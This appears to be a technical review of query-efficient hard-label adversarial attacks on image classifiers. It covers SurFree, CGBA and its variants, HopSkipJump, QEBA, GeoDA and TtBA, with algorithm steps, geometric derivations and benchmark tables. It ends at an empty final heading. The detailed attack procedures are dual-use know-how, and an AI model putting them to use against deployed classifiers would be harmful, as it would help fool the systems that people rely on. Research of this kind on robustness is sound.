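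The geometry also gives a rough estimate of how quickly the distance shrinks. After a perfect search in one plane, the new u points along the part of the normal vector that lies in that plane. The squared cosine between u and the normal vector has then grown by the squared component of the normal vector along v, which averages 1/d for a random direction in d dimensions. If the starting direction is random too, the squared cosine after k further directions is about (k + 1)/d, and the distance is about √(d/(k + 1)) times the shortest possible. The first few directions shorten the distance a lot, but the hundredth shortens it by only about 0.5%. Halving the distance takes about four times as many directions.

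Results on real networks come fairly close to this rule. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, ran SurFree on 1,000 ImageNet pictures without restricting it to a subspace. On Inception-v4, the mean distance was 38.48 after 2,000 queries and 16.37 after 8,000, so quadrupling the queries reduced the distance by a factor of 2.35. On a Swin Transformer, the factor was 2.26.

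An attacker who knew which directions contained most of the normal vector would try those first, but finding them would require the kind of estimate that SurFree is meant to avoid.

For a smooth, convex boundary that isn't flat, Maho and colleagues cite a result on coordinate descent, a method that improves one coordinate at a time. Cycling repeatedly through all directions leads to a local minimum, at an expected rate about equal to gradient descent's worst-case rate. But with a budget of a few thousand queries, the attack never completes one cycle.

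### The algorithm

Once a binary search has found the first boundary point, SurFree repeats these steps, shown with the published settings:

1. Draw a random direction and remove the parts of it that lie along u and along the last 100 directions.
2. Query the points on the circle at +30°, −30°, +20°, −20°, +10° and −10°, in that order, and stop at the first wrong label.
3. If all six labels are correct, give up the direction, reduce the maximum angle (at first 30°) by 2%, and return to step 1.
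4. If one label is wrong, run a binary search of at most ten halvings between that angle and the next larger one. The result is the new boundary point. Divide the maximum angle by 0.98.

Step 2 is called the sign search because it finds the side of u on which the boundary is closer. It tries large angles first because they reduce the distance most. On a flat boundary, the queries at +10° and −10° would be enough to reject a useless direction, so four of the six queries are redundant. Maho and colleagues also tried more than three angles per side, but this didn't help because the binary search refines the angle anyway.

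SurFree adapts the maximum angle to the boundary by enlarging it after each success and shrinking it by the same factor after each failure. The angle therefore drifts towards a level at which about half of the directions succeed. The Boundary Attack tunes its step size in a similar way. The adjustment is slow, since going from 30° to 3° takes 114 more failures than successes, and 114 failures at six queries each use 684 queries. Even so, Maho and colleagues found that the adjustment factor made no significant difference as long as there was some adjustment.

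The circle argument requires v to be at right angles to u. Removing the last 100 directions from v as well keeps the attack from searching the same part of the space again. This hardly matters on ImageNet, where random directions are already almost at right angles to one another and only about 2.6% of a new direction's length lies in the space spanned by the last 100. On MNIST, which has 784 pixel values, the figure is about 36%.

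A failed direction uses six queries and a successful one at most 16. With 1,000 queries, SurFree can therefore try roughly 60 to 170 directions, which is at most about a thousandth of a full set.

### A worked step

If the boundary point is at distance 10 from the source and the best angle ψ in the plane is 60°, the closest boundary point in that plane is at distance 10 × cos 60° = 5.

The sign search first queries +30°, at distance 8.66, and gets a wrong label. SurFree then runs its binary search between 30° and 40°. Every midpoint is below 60°, so every label is wrong and the search converges to 40°. The new distance is 10 × cos 40° = 7.66, whereas 60° would give 5.

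The next step can't recover the missing 20° because its new direction is perpendicular to both the new u and the old v, and so to the whole plane that SurFree has just searched. SurFree can't recover those 20° until the old v drops off the list of 100 directions.

The cap only matters when ψ is above 40°. If ψ were −25°, the queries at +30°, −30° and +20° would return the correct label, and the query at −20° would return a wrong one. The binary search between −20° and −30° would then find −25°, at distance 9.06. Angles as large as 60° are likely only at the very start. The rate derived above gives a typical ψ of about 6° after 100 directions, so the cap has little effect in the long run.

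### When the boundary is curved

If the region of wrong labels bulges towards the source, the closest point in the plane lies inside the circle, between the two boundary points that the attacker already knows. SurFree has an optional interpolation step for this case, which Maho and colleagues took from the 2007 watermarking attack. After the binary search has found an angle θ*, the attacker measures the boundary's distance δ along the line at half that angle. This gives three pairs of angle and distance: (0, R), (θ*/2, δ) and (θ*, R cos θ*). A parabola through them has its minimum at

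θ̂ = (θ*/4) × (4δ − R(cos θ* + 3)) / (2δ − R(cos θ* + 1)).

One more binary search finds the boundary at that angle, and the attack continues from the closest point found.

Maho and colleagues tested this option on 100 MNIST images with four versions of the attack: the sign search alone, the sign search followed by binary search, and each of these with interpolation. The sign search alone kept up with the others only at the beginning. Interpolation sometimes reduced the distance a lot, but it needs two extra binary searches per direction, which slowed the attack overall. It also made the results vary more across 20 attacks on the same image. The sign search followed by binary search without interpolation, which treats the boundary as flat, was the best compromise, and they used it as the standard attack.

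Sun has since estimated the boundary's curvature relative to the current distance from the source, and reports the average of its logarithm. The logarithm is zero when the boundary bends like a circle whose radius equals that distance, and higher when it bends more sharply. For untargeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier, the average was between −0.89 and 0.12, depending on the distance. For targeted attacks, it was between 2.23 and 3.24. If these are natural logarithms, the targeted averages correspond to a radius of about a ninth of the distance or less. Sun measured curvature in the planes that CGBA chooses, so the values in SurFree's random planes may differ.

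In untargeted attacks, the boundary curves noticeably over the whole distance to the source, but SurFree's later steps cover only a small part of that distance. A 6° step moves the image by about a tenth of its current distance from the source, and the boundary is nearly flat over that length.

SurFree's results don't seem to worsen much more than HopSkipJump's in targeted attacks, even though the flat approximation should be much worse there. In the test by Xu and colleagues on Inception-v4, SurFree's mean distance after 10,000 queries was 13.82 for untargeted attacks and 39.00 for targeted ones, while HopSkipJump's was 11.65 and 32.95. Both increased by a factor of about 2.8. On the Swin Transformer, SurFree's increased by a factor of 2.3 and HopSkipJump's by 2.0.

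### Which random directions to draw

SurFree draws its ImageNet directions from a low-frequency subspace. It picks −1, 0 or 1 at random for the lower-frequency half of the coefficients in each block of 8 × 8 pixels.

Before transforming back, SurFree also multiplies each random value by a number that depends on the source image's coefficient at that frequency. Maho and colleagues call this shaping and take it from watermarking, where noise was well known to be harder to see in places where the picture already has similar detail. They compared no shaping, shaping in proportion to the coefficient, and shaping by its hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The hyperbolic tangent leaves coefficients near zero almost unchanged and adds about the same amount of noise to all large ones.

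The table gives the mean distance on ImageNet for each choice.

| Directions | Share of coefficients | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, no transform | 100% | 27.23 | 17.20 |
| 8 × 8 blocks, no shaping | 50% | 19.49 | 10.69 |
| 8 × 8 blocks, no shaping | 25% | 18.26 | 9.93 |
| 8 × 8 blocks, proportional | 50% | 20.11 | 11.96 |
| 8 × 8 blocks, proportional | 25% | 20.29 | 12.22 |
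| 8 × 8 blocks, hyperbolic tangent | 50% | 17.38 | 10.22 |
| 8 × 8 blocks, hyperbolic tangent | 25% | 18.20 | 10.61 |

Most of the improvement comes from the blocks, and shaping by the hyperbolic tangent adds only a little at 1,000 queries. Proportional shaping makes the results worse. Maho and colleagues explain that it concentrates too much of the change on a few large coefficients when the picture has sharp edges.

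They chose the hyperbolic tangent with half the coefficients because it did best at 100 queries, although unshaped blocks with a quarter of the coefficients did slightly better at 1,000. The attack is randomized and the table has no error margins, so differences of a few tenths may be due to chance.

### The original benchmark

Maho and colleagues compared SurFree with HopSkipJump, GeoDA and QEBA on 350 ImageNet pictures that a ResNet-18 classified correctly. Their preprint gives the network's accuracy as 0.3024, which is its error rate, and the published version corrects it to 0.6976. The mistake doesn't affect the results, because the test used only correctly classified pictures.

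All four attacks started from the same adversarial example for each picture, so none had a better start. The table gives the success rates at three distance limits, which correspond to average changes of about 20, 7 and 3 steps out of 255 per pixel value.

| Queries | Distance limit | SurFree | QEBA | GeoDA | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 90% | 71% | 79% | 56% |
| 500 | 10 | 44% | 32% | 25% | 13% |
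| 500 | 5 | 23% | 17% | 14% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 96% | 88% | 93% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 57% | 46% | 52% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 31% | 30% | 21% | 9% |
| 2,000 | 30 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 73% | 69% | 70% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 50% | 47% | 39% | 13% |

SurFree has the highest success rate in every row, but its lead shrinks as the budget grows. At 500 queries and a limit of 10, it is 12 percentage points ahead of QEBA. At 1,000 queries and a limit of 5, it is one point ahead, which is three or four pictures out of 350.

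Mahmood and Rathbun describe SurFree as an attack that can create an adversarial example with 500 queries or fewer. Within 500 queries, SurFree succeeded on 90% of the pictures under the loosest limit on how much a picture could be changed, and on 23% under the strictest.

Estimating the normal vector becomes worthwhile with larger query budgets. QEBA's mean distance falls below SurFree's at about 3,750 queries. After 10,000 queries, the mean distance is 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for HopSkipJump (with smaller estimates, starting at 10 queries) and 4.63 for GeoDA. On MNIST, where SurFree worked directly on pixels, it stayed ahead until about 5,000 queries.

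The ImageNet comparison doesn't isolate the effect of skipping the estimates, because SurFree used shaped 8 × 8 blocks, while QEBA and GeoDA used a transform of the whole image and HopSkipJump worked on pixels. When Maho and colleagues gave SurFree a whole-image transform too, it led for only about 800 queries. Much of its lead between 800 and 3,750 queries therefore comes from the blocks, which an attack that estimates the normal vector could also use.

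Results also differ a lot from picture to picture. Maho and colleagues show three pictures they chose as easy, medium and difficult for SurFree. The table gives the distances after 1,000 queries.

| Picture | SurFree | QEBA | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickadee (easy) | 0.9 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| King penguin (medium) | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Warthog (difficult) | 13.5 | 13.6 | 18.9 |

On the penguin image, both attacks that estimate the normal vector got about twice as close to the original as SurFree did. On the chickadee image, QEBA's result kept the label "stingray" throughout. Maho and colleagues report that QEBA often keeps the label of its random starting point and sometimes gets stuck in a local minimum far from the best solution.

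They also measured computing time. For 1,000 queries on one picture, HopSkipJump took 4.1 seconds, SurFree 7.8, GeoDA 9.6 and QEBA 9.8.

### Tests by other groups

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, reran SurFree on 200 pictures for each of five ImageNet models. On ResNet-18 with 1,000 queries, SurFree found adversarial images within a distance of 3.9 from the original for 36% of the pictures, compared with 30.5% for GeoDA. At a looser limit of 19.4, SurFree reached 87% and GeoDA 90%. Their own attack reached 51.5% at the tighter limit and 94% at the looser one.

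The Triangle Attack also searches random planes through the source and the current adversarial example, without estimating the normal vector. Unlike SurFree, it doesn't return to the boundary after each step. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues added a binary search back to the boundary, the success rate fell, and it fell further as they made the search more precise. SurFree did better with its binary search than without it in the MNIST test, but that search looks for the best angle. The Triangle Attack has its own angle search, limited to two rounds. The two results are consistent if a rough search for the angle helps enough to justify its queries and an exact return to the boundary doesn't.

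SurFree did much worse in the tests by Xu and colleagues. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, its mean distance was 38.48, compared with 16.54 for QEBA, although SurFree had been slightly ahead at that budget in the original benchmark. The two tests used different models and picture sizes, but the main reason is probably that Xu and colleagues ran SurFree without its 8 × 8 blocks or any other subspace, while QEBA kept its own. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same SurFree figures for this model, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

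HopSkipJump is the fairer comparison in these tables because it also searched the full space. On Inception-v4, SurFree was ahead after 2,000 queries (38.48 against 44.53), almost level after 4,000 (26.35 against 26.31) and behind after 10,000 (13.82 against 11.65). On the vision transformer ViT, Ma, Xu and colleagues found SurFree almost level with HopSkipJump at 2,000 queries (19.02 against 19.39) and behind at 10,000 (6.30 against 5.64).

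## CGBA: estimating which way the boundary faces, then searching along a semicircle

SurFree doesn't estimate the normal vector because doing so takes queries that don't improve the image. *CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) keeps the estimate and uses it to choose the plane for a semicircle search like SurFree's. A variant, CGBA-H, is meant for targeted attacks, where the boundary curves much more sharply. All distances in this section are L2.

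### How labels reveal the normal vector

To estimate the boundary's normal vector, the attacker starts from a boundary point, adds small random noise to it N times and queries each noisy copy. If the boundary is locally flat, noise that produces a wrong label points at least slightly towards the wrong-label side, and noise that produces the correct label points the other way. The attacker reverses the sign of the noise in the second group and averages all N noise vectors. The parts along the normal vector then add up, while the parts in other directions mostly cancel.

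In n dimensions, the sum of the parts along the normal grows in proportion to N, and everything else grows in proportion to √(N·n). As long as N is much smaller than n, the cosine between the estimate and the true normal is therefore about

0.8 × ρ × √(N/n).

Here ρ is the share of the normal vector's length that lies in the space from which the attacker draws the noise, so it is 1 if the noise covers all dimensions. *QEBA* contains a proof of a bound of this form. With 100 probes in all 150,528 dimensions, the cosine is about 0.02. In a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions, the *QEBA* experiments found a ρ of 0.5, which doubles the cosine to about 0.04. (The paper gives 0.06, but its own bound allows at most 0.052.)

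A cosine of 0.04 means the estimate is almost 88° away from the true normal, the direction the attacker wants. Each estimate is better than a random direction but still far from correct.

### HopSkipJump, QEBA, GeoDA and the Tangent Attack

HopSkipJump moves from the boundary point along the estimated normal, into the region of wrong labels, and then runs a binary search back towards the source. At iteration t, it first tries a step of 1/√t times its current distance from the source, then halves the step until the label is wrong. Chen and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and slightly faster-shrinking steps, this procedure converges to a point where the line from the source meets the boundary at a right angle, though this point may be only a local minimum. HopSkipJump also subtracts the average label from every label before averaging the noise, because the boundary point lies slightly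 on the wrong-label side, so the two labels are not equally common.

QEBA follows the same steps but draws its noise from a smaller subspace. Attackers can enlarge small noise images by interpolation, use only low frequencies, or take the main directions of variation among gradients from their own reference models.

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) treats the boundary as a plane. After each estimate of the normal, it goes back to the source and searches in a straight line along that normal, so its result depends directly on the accuracy of the latest estimate. Rahmati and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed query budget among the estimates. Each later iteration reduces the effect of early errors by a factor λ, so the early estimates can be rough, and the best number of queries grows by a factor of λ^(−2/3) per iteration. They chose λ = 0.6 after trying several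 values on ten images, which gives the growth of about 40% mentioned earlier.

The Tangent Attack changes HopSkipJump's step. It places a hemisphere around the boundary point, on the side of the estimated normal, and moves to the point where a line from the source just touches the hemisphere. It then returns to the boundary by binary search along that line. Among all steps of the same length, this one changes the direction from the source the most, which helps if the boundary is flat and the step doesn't overshoot. The gain was small when Reza and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. After 20,000 queries, the median distance was 1.70 for the Tangent Attack and 1.79 for HopSkipJump.

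GeoDA's results depend more on who ran the test. In the original comparison, on 350 pictures and the same type of network, GeoDA reached a median of 1.01 after 20,000 queries, while HopSkipJump reached 1.85. In the rerun by Reza and colleagues, GeoDA was ahead for the first 5,000 queries but ended at 2.20, behind HopSkipJump. GeoDA schedules its estimates for a query budget chosen in advance, so different settings may explain part of the difference between the two tests.

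### What a straight search loses

On a flat boundary, a straight-line search along a direction whose cosine with the true normal is 0.04 meets the boundary at 25 times the shortest distance. The search is wasted if the attacker already has a closer boundary point. On a curved boundary, the line may never reach the region of wrong labels.

The estimate is also inaccurate inside the search plane, which contains the source, the current boundary point and the estimated normal. Sun checked this on a CIFAR-10 classifier by making a second estimate with 100 probes confined to the plane. It differed by about 40° from the estimate made with CGBA's usual number of probes.

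CGBA searches along a semicircle in this plane, from the current boundary point to the source. The label is wrong at one end and correct at the other, so it must change somewhere in between, whatever the shape of the boundary. No point on the semicircle is farther from the source than the current boundary point, so the distance can't increase. But it may barely decrease if the label changes right next to the starting point.

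If the boundary is flat, the semicircle contains the closest boundary point in the plane, as it does for SurFree. The new direction then combines the old direction and the latest estimate in the best proportion. While the cosines are small, each new estimate increases the direction's squared cosine with the true normal by roughly the estimate's own squared cosine with that normal. So CGBA builds on all its estimates, and none has to be accurate. GeoDA discards the old direction each time, which is why it needs large estimates near the end.

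Like CGBA, HopSkipJump keeps the old direction, because each step starts from the current boundary point. But HopSkipJump turns by an angle set in advance, while CGBA searches for the best one. If the estimated normal is at right angles to the current direction, HopSkipJump's angle has a tangent of 1/√t. On a flat boundary, with the number of probes growing as √t, the best angle has a tangent of about 1.2/√t. The fixed step is already close to the best one, so searching along a semicircle would hardly improve it. CGBA's advantage over HopSkipJump must come from boundaries that aren't flat, or from other changes such as the low-frequency subspace.

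### The algorithm

Once a binary search has found the first boundary point, CGBA repeats these steps:

1. At iteration t, query 30√t probes around the boundary point and estimate the normal vector.
2. Query points on the semicircle at 45°, 67.5°, 78.75° and so on, halving the remaining angle to 90° each time, until the label is correct.
3. Run a binary search along the arc between the current boundary point and the first correctly labelled point.
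4. Stop when the two ends are at most 0.0001 apart, and take the wrong-label end as the new boundary point.

The attacker measures these angles at the source, from the direction of the current boundary point. SurFree has to test both sides of that direction, but CGBA tries only one because the labels of its probes have already shown on which side the boundary is closer.

In the earlier example, the boundary point is at distance 10 and the best angle is 60°. CGBA gets a wrong label at 45° and the correct one at 67.5°. Its binary search then finds 60°, which gives a distance of 5, while SurFree's distance was 7.66.

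The noise has a standard deviation of 0.0002 per pixel value when values run from 0 to 1. That is about a twentieth of one step on the 0–255 scale, so the attack needs a classifier that accepts unrounded values. With noise in all dimensions, a probe typically moves 0.0002 along the normal, twice the tolerance of the binary search, so the attacker sees both labels. In the ImageNet tests, Reza and colleagues restricted the noise to the lowest quarter of the frequencies in each direction.

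### How many estimates fit in a budget

After T iterations, CGBA has used 30(√1 + √2 + … + √T) probes, or about 20·T^1.5. If it used queries only for probes, 1,000 queries would cover roughly 13 iterations and 10,000 would cover roughly 63.

The searches also use part of the query budget. If the boundary point is at distance 6 and the label at 45° is correct, the two ends of the arc are 4.2 apart, and narrowing that gap to 0.0001 takes 16 queries. At distance 80 it takes 20. With the searches included, about 11 iterations fit in 1,000 queries and 58 in 10,000, so the searches use about a fifth of the smaller budget and less than a tenth of the larger one.

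HopSkipJump starts with 100 probes, so it gets through fewer iterations. Rahmati and colleagues counted 6 in 1,000 queries and 42 in 20,000.

CGBA's individual estimates of the boundary's normal remain poor throughout. With a ρ of 0.5, the cosine between the estimated and true normals is about 0.02 for the first 30 probes and 0.06 for the roughly 230 probes of the 58th iteration.

### A boundary shaped like a parabola

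Reza and colleagues compare the straight search with the semicircle on a simple curved boundary. They put the source at the origin of the search plane and let the wrong labels fill the region above the parabola

y = x²/(4p) + h.

The closest boundary point is straight above the source, at distance h. The boundary curves more sharply as p gets smaller. Both searches use the exact normal within the plane, which is better information than a real attacker has.

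When p is infinite, the boundary is flat and both searches find the closest point. At the other extreme, the line from the source to the current boundary point only touches the parabola. The normal at that point is at right angles to the line, so the straight search sets off at a right angle to the current direction. What happens next depends on how steeply the line rises from the x-axis:

- Below 45°, the straight search finds a closer boundary point.
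- At exactly 45°, it goes from (2h, 2h) to the mirror image at (−2h, 2h). Both points are at distance 2.83h, and the next iteration leads straight back, so the attack never converges.
- Above 45°, it misses the region of wrong labels.

The semicircular search finds a new boundary point in all three cases. At 45°, that point's distance is 1.12h, 60% less than with the straight search.

The semicircle search also did better than the line search on real images, not only in the extreme case where the line just touches the boundary. Reza and colleagues gave both searches the same first boundary point and the same estimated normal on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The semicircle search ended much closer to the source, however many probes they used to estimate the normal.

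Both the parabola and this experiment concern the straight search used by GeoDA and the similar attack qFool, not the step from the boundary point that HopSkipJump and QEBA use.

### Why targeted attacks meet sharper curves

In an untargeted attack on ImageNet, the adversarial region covers all 999 classes other than the source's own. In a targeted attack, it covers only the target class and has other classes on many sides. A plane through the source often intersects only a narrow part of that region.

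Reza and colleagues plotted the boundary in the search plane for five untargeted and five targeted attacks, using 400 probes per estimate. The boundary was nearly flat in the untargeted attacks and curved sharply around a narrow region in the targeted ones. Ten attacks is a small sample, but the results agree with Sun's measurements on 50 pairs of images, described in the section on SurFree.

The semicircular search is inefficient when the adversarial region is narrow. The arc starts almost sideways from the current boundary point, so it soon leaves the region, before getting much closer to the source.

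CGBA-H therefore uses the semicircle only to choose a direction. Let θ be the angle between the current direction and the estimated normal. CGBA-H queries the semicircle at θ/2, θ/4, θ/8 and so on until it gets a wrong label. From there it runs a binary search in a straight line towards the source.

Suppose the region of wrong labels in the plane is a disc of radius 1 whose centre is at distance 10 from the source. This is about as curved as the flattest targeted boundaries that Sun measured on ImageNet. The closest boundary point is at distance 9, the current one is at 9.37, and the exact normal is at 53° to the current direction.

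- CGBA gets the correct label at 45°. Its binary search ends where the arc leaves the disc, at 8.6° and distance 9.26.
- CGBA-H gets the correct label at 26.6° and 13.3° and a wrong one at 6.6°. The straight search from there ends at distance 9.06.

CGBA achieves 29% of the possible reduction and CGBA-H 84%.

On a flat boundary CGBA-H should do slightly worse than CGBA, because it doesn't look for the best angle in the plane. The loss is small in practice. In the untargeted test on ResNet-50, CGBA-H's median distance after 20,000 queries was 0.62, compared with 0.59 for CGBA. After 1,000 queries, CGBA-H was slightly ahead.

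### Targeted results on ImageNet

The table gives the median distance over 1,000 pairs of ImageNet pictures on ResNet-50. The AHA attack draws its random steps around the mean of its earlier queries.

| Queries | HopSkipJump | Tangent Attack | AHA | CGBA | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64.27 | 63.09 | 56.55 | 78.99 | 56.01 |
| 2,500 | 51.54 | 46.55 | 37.91 | 63.60 | 36.86 |
| 5,000 | 34.58 | 31.94 | 23.04 | 41.71 | 21.83 |
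| 10,000 | 17.68 | 16.95 | 11.46 | 17.26 | 9.47 |
| 20,000 | 7.99 | 7.87 | 8.23 | 5.38 | 4.03 |

CGBA ranks last for the first 5,000 queries and second after 20,000. Reza and colleagues attribute the improvement to the boundary looking flatter from the source once the boundary point is closer to the source. CGBA-H leads at every budget, but by only about 1% over AHA at 1,000 queries. Even its best distance is several times that of an untargeted attack with the same budget.

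HopSkipJump and the Tangent Attack searched all dimensions, while AHA and both versions of CGBA searched only a subspace. QEBA, which is essentially HopSkipJump in a subspace, would have been a fairer comparison, but Reza and colleagues didn't include it. Another of their experiments suggests that the subspace explains only a small part of the lead in targeted attacks. On 100 pairs, CGBA-H reached 9.57 after 10,000 queries with a quarter of the frequencies in each direction, and 11.17 with three quarters. Both are well below HopSkipJump's 17.68, although that figure comes from a different sample. With a twelfth of the frequencies, CGBA-H reached 15.94, so the subspace can also be too small.

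CGBA can progress much more slowly than this. In one comparison in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), its targeted distance fell only from 88.3 after 1,000 queries to 83.1 after 10,000, while CGBA-H's fell from 79.3 to 58.1. CGBA-H was also ahead in the original tests, but an attacker can't count on CGBA catching up by 10,000 queries.

### The reversal on CIFAR-10

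On CIFAR-10, CGBA eventually overtakes CGBA-H in targeted attacks. Reza and colleagues ran every attack on this dataset without a subspace, which makes the comparison with HopSkipJump fairer. The table gives median distances over 1,000 pairs for two networks, PreActResNet-18 and the wide residual network WRN-40.

| Network | Queries | HopSkipJump | CGBA | CGBA-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 1,000 | 1.771 | 2.012 | 1.257 |
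| PreActResNet-18 | 5,000 | 0.421 | 0.391 | 0.385 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 10,000 | 0.304 | 0.291 | 0.296 |
| PreActResNet-18 | 20,000 | 0.252 | 0.247 | 0.251 |
| WRN-40 | 1,000 | 4.028 | 6.221 | 2.690 |
| WRN-40 | 5,000 | 0.596 | 0.578 | 0.465 |
| WRN-40 | 10,000 | 0.336 | 0.312 | 0.302 |
| WRN-40 | 20,000 | 0.244 | 0.231 | 0.238 |

CGBA takes the lead at 7,500 queries on the first network and at 15,000 on the second. Reza and colleagues say this is because the target class has a wider region when there are ten classes instead of 1,000, and because the boundary flattens relative to the distance as the attack gets closer to the source.

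Sun's measurements on another CIFAR-10 network support the second reason. The average logarithm of the targeted curvature fell from 1.17 at distances between 3 and 4 to −1.66 at distances below 1. If these are natural logarithms, the radius of the boundary's curve grew from about a third of the distance to about five times it. On ImageNet, the average was still 2.23 at distances below 10, so CGBA rarely gets the flat boundary it needs, which is consistent with the lack of a reversal in the ImageNet results.

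The reversal is too small to matter to an attacker. After 20,000 queries, the distances for CGBA and CGBA-H differ by at most 0.007, or about 0.03 of one of the 255 intensity steps per pixel value. HopSkipJump is only 2% to 6% behind CGBA by then. The choice of attack matters much more at 1,000 queries, where CGBA-H's distance is 29% to 33% below HopSkipJump's and less than half of CGBA's on WRN-40.

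### Using the curvature itself

CGBA-H allows for a curved boundary without measuring the curvature. Sun's Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack measures it during the search.

The attack begins with CGBA's semicircle search, which gives it a second boundary point in the plane. It assumes that the boundary between the old point and the new one is an arc of a circle. Many circles pass through two given points, and each has its own closest point to the source. Together, these closest points form a curve that runs from the new boundary point to the source. If the old boundary point is at distance 1 and the new one at angle γ, the curve consists of the points at distance r and angle θ that satisfy

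(tan γ cos θ − sin θ)r² − r tan γ + sin θ = 0.

A binary search along this curve finds the point where the label changes, which also determines the curvature of the boundary. In the disc example above, the search would find the exact closest point, at distance 9.

Two searches per iteration use more queries than one, so Sun added a rule for stopping the semicircle search early. The search first stops at a tolerance 1,000 times its final one, and the attack tests a single point on the new curve. If that point's label is wrong, the attack continues along the curve; otherwise it finishes the semicircle search. A second setting, α, limits how far the search follows the curve, because following the full curve sometimes led to a local minimum. At α = 0 the path is a straight line, as in CGBA-H.

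Sun ran 15 iterations of targeted attacks on 100 pairs of ImageNet pictures with a standard ResNet-50. The table gives the mean distances.

| Queries | CGBA | CGBA-H | Sun's attack, α = 1 | Sun's attack, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 96.93 | 82.78 | 81.72 | 82.25 |
| 500 | 94.11 | 74.13 | 73.86 | 73.85 |
| 750 | 91.63 | 68.60 | 68.37 | 67.69 |
| 1,000 | 89.05 | 63.91 | 64.23 | 62.78 |

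With α = 0.75, the distance after 1,000 queries is 30% lower than CGBA's but less than 2% lower than CGBA-H's. The simpler variant, CGBA-H, therefore already achieves nearly all of the improvement over CGBA. Sun gives no error margins for these means, and the lead of about one unit over CGBA-H, averaged over 100 pairs, could be due to chance.

### TtBA

*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) also combines the current direction with the estimated normal, but chooses the mixture by a fixed rule. A weight k sets how much of the normal goes into the new direction. At k = 0 the direction stays the same. As k grows, the direction turns towards the normal, and the boundary radius typically falls and then rises again. The attack uses a binary search to find k_bridge, the weight at which the radius returns to its value at k = 0, and then sets k to two thirds of k_bridge.

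The two-thirds rule is empirical. On a flat boundary, the radius is the same at equal angles on both sides of the best direction, so for small angles the best weight would be about half of k_bridge. A better result at two thirds suggests the radius tends to rise faster beyond the best direction than it falls on the way there.

The value of k_bridge also indicates how sharply the boundary curves. On a sharply curved boundary, even a small turn brings the radius back to its current value, so k_bridge is small. Wang and colleagues use it to detect when the attack is stuck at a local minimum and to move it elsewhere. CGBA has no such check. It never accepts a larger distance, so it can't leave a local minimum by first moving away from the source.

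Wang and colleagues tested TtBA on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They report that it outperformed earlier targeted and untargeted attacks on most of the datasets and models. Liu and colleagues describe TtBA as more efficient than other attacks that estimate the normal vector.

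## Is estimating which way the boundary faces worth the queries?

SurFree uses every query to try new directions, while CGBA estimates the boundary's normal vector and then searches along a semicircle. Maho and colleagues skipped this estimate to save queries, although they noted that the theoretical arguments conflict and need investigation. Reza and colleagues write "we refute this claim", because CGBA gets closer to the source image with the same number of queries. Both attacks search the same kind of semicircle, so the dispute is about whether a plane containing an estimated normal improves on a random plane enough to justify the queries used for the estimate. All distances in this section are L2.

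### A calculation for a flat boundary

This calculation isn't taken from any of the papers, although it later uses a formula from one of them. Suppose the boundary is flat, the space has n dimensions, and the angle between the current direction and the true normal has cosine c. The distance to the boundary along the current direction is then 1/c times the shortest distance.

The normal has a part along the current direction, with squared length c², and a remainder with squared length 1 − c². If the attacker draws k random directions at right angles to the current one and to each other, they contain on average about k/n of the remainder's squared length. An attacker who explores all k directions exactly therefore raises the squared cosine to c² + (k/n)(1 − c²), and the distance shrinks by the factor

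c / √(c² + (k/n)(1 − c²)).

If c is 0.1, the attacker starts at ten times the shortest distance. Exploring 1% of the directions reduces the distance to 71% of its starting value, and exploring 10% reduces it to 30%.

For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 dimensions, 1% is about 1,505 directions. SurFree uses six queries on a failed direction and up to 16 on a successful one, or roughly ten on average, so exploring 1,505 directions takes about 15,000 queries. In a subspace of 9,408 dimensions, 1% is only 94 directions, which take about 940 queries.

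### One bit per direction

CGBA learns much less about each direction it probes, but it pays only one query for it. Xu and colleagues give a formula for an estimate built from q such probes, each of which reveals only a sign. The expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true vector is

(2(q − 1)/π + 1) / n.

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* derived this result earlier. Both papers apply it to attacks that search over rays and use probes at right angles to one another. CGBA draws its probes independently, but in so many dimensions they are nearly at right angles, so the formula is a good approximation for CGBA too.

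CGBA's first iteration uses 30 probes. With that many, the cosine between the estimated and true normals is typically about 0.011 in 150,528 dimensions. In a 9,408-dimensional subspace, the cosine between the estimate and the part of the true normal inside that subspace is typically about 0.045.

These cosines are small, but exact measurements wouldn't make them much larger. If the attacker knew the normal's component along each of the q directions exactly, the expected squared cosine would be q/n. The signs alone give about 2/π of that, or 64%. SurFree therefore uses around ten queries on a direction when one query would provide almost two thirds of the benefit.

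CGBA also has to search the semicircle after each estimate, which takes about 18 queries. Its first iteration uses 48 queries in total and adds about 19/n to the squared cosine, while SurFree adds about 5/n with the same number of queries. Over 1,000 queries, CGBA adds about 500/n and SurFree about 100/n. If both worked in the same space and started from a poor direction, SurFree would be 2.2 times as far from the source as CGBA after 1,000 queries and 2.4 times as far after 10,000.

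By this calculation, CGBA could use far fewer probes and still beat SurFree. If SurFree needed ten queries per direction, CGBA would need only three probes per iteration to keep up. It would need six if SurFree needed only six queries per direction. ScioWire's *When does gradient estimation improve black-box adversarial attacks?* summarises a paper that derives a similar threshold. The paper calculates the expected progress of both attacks and uses it to find the smallest number of estimation queries at which CGBA makes more progress than SurFree for the same total number of queries.

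### What the flat model leaves out

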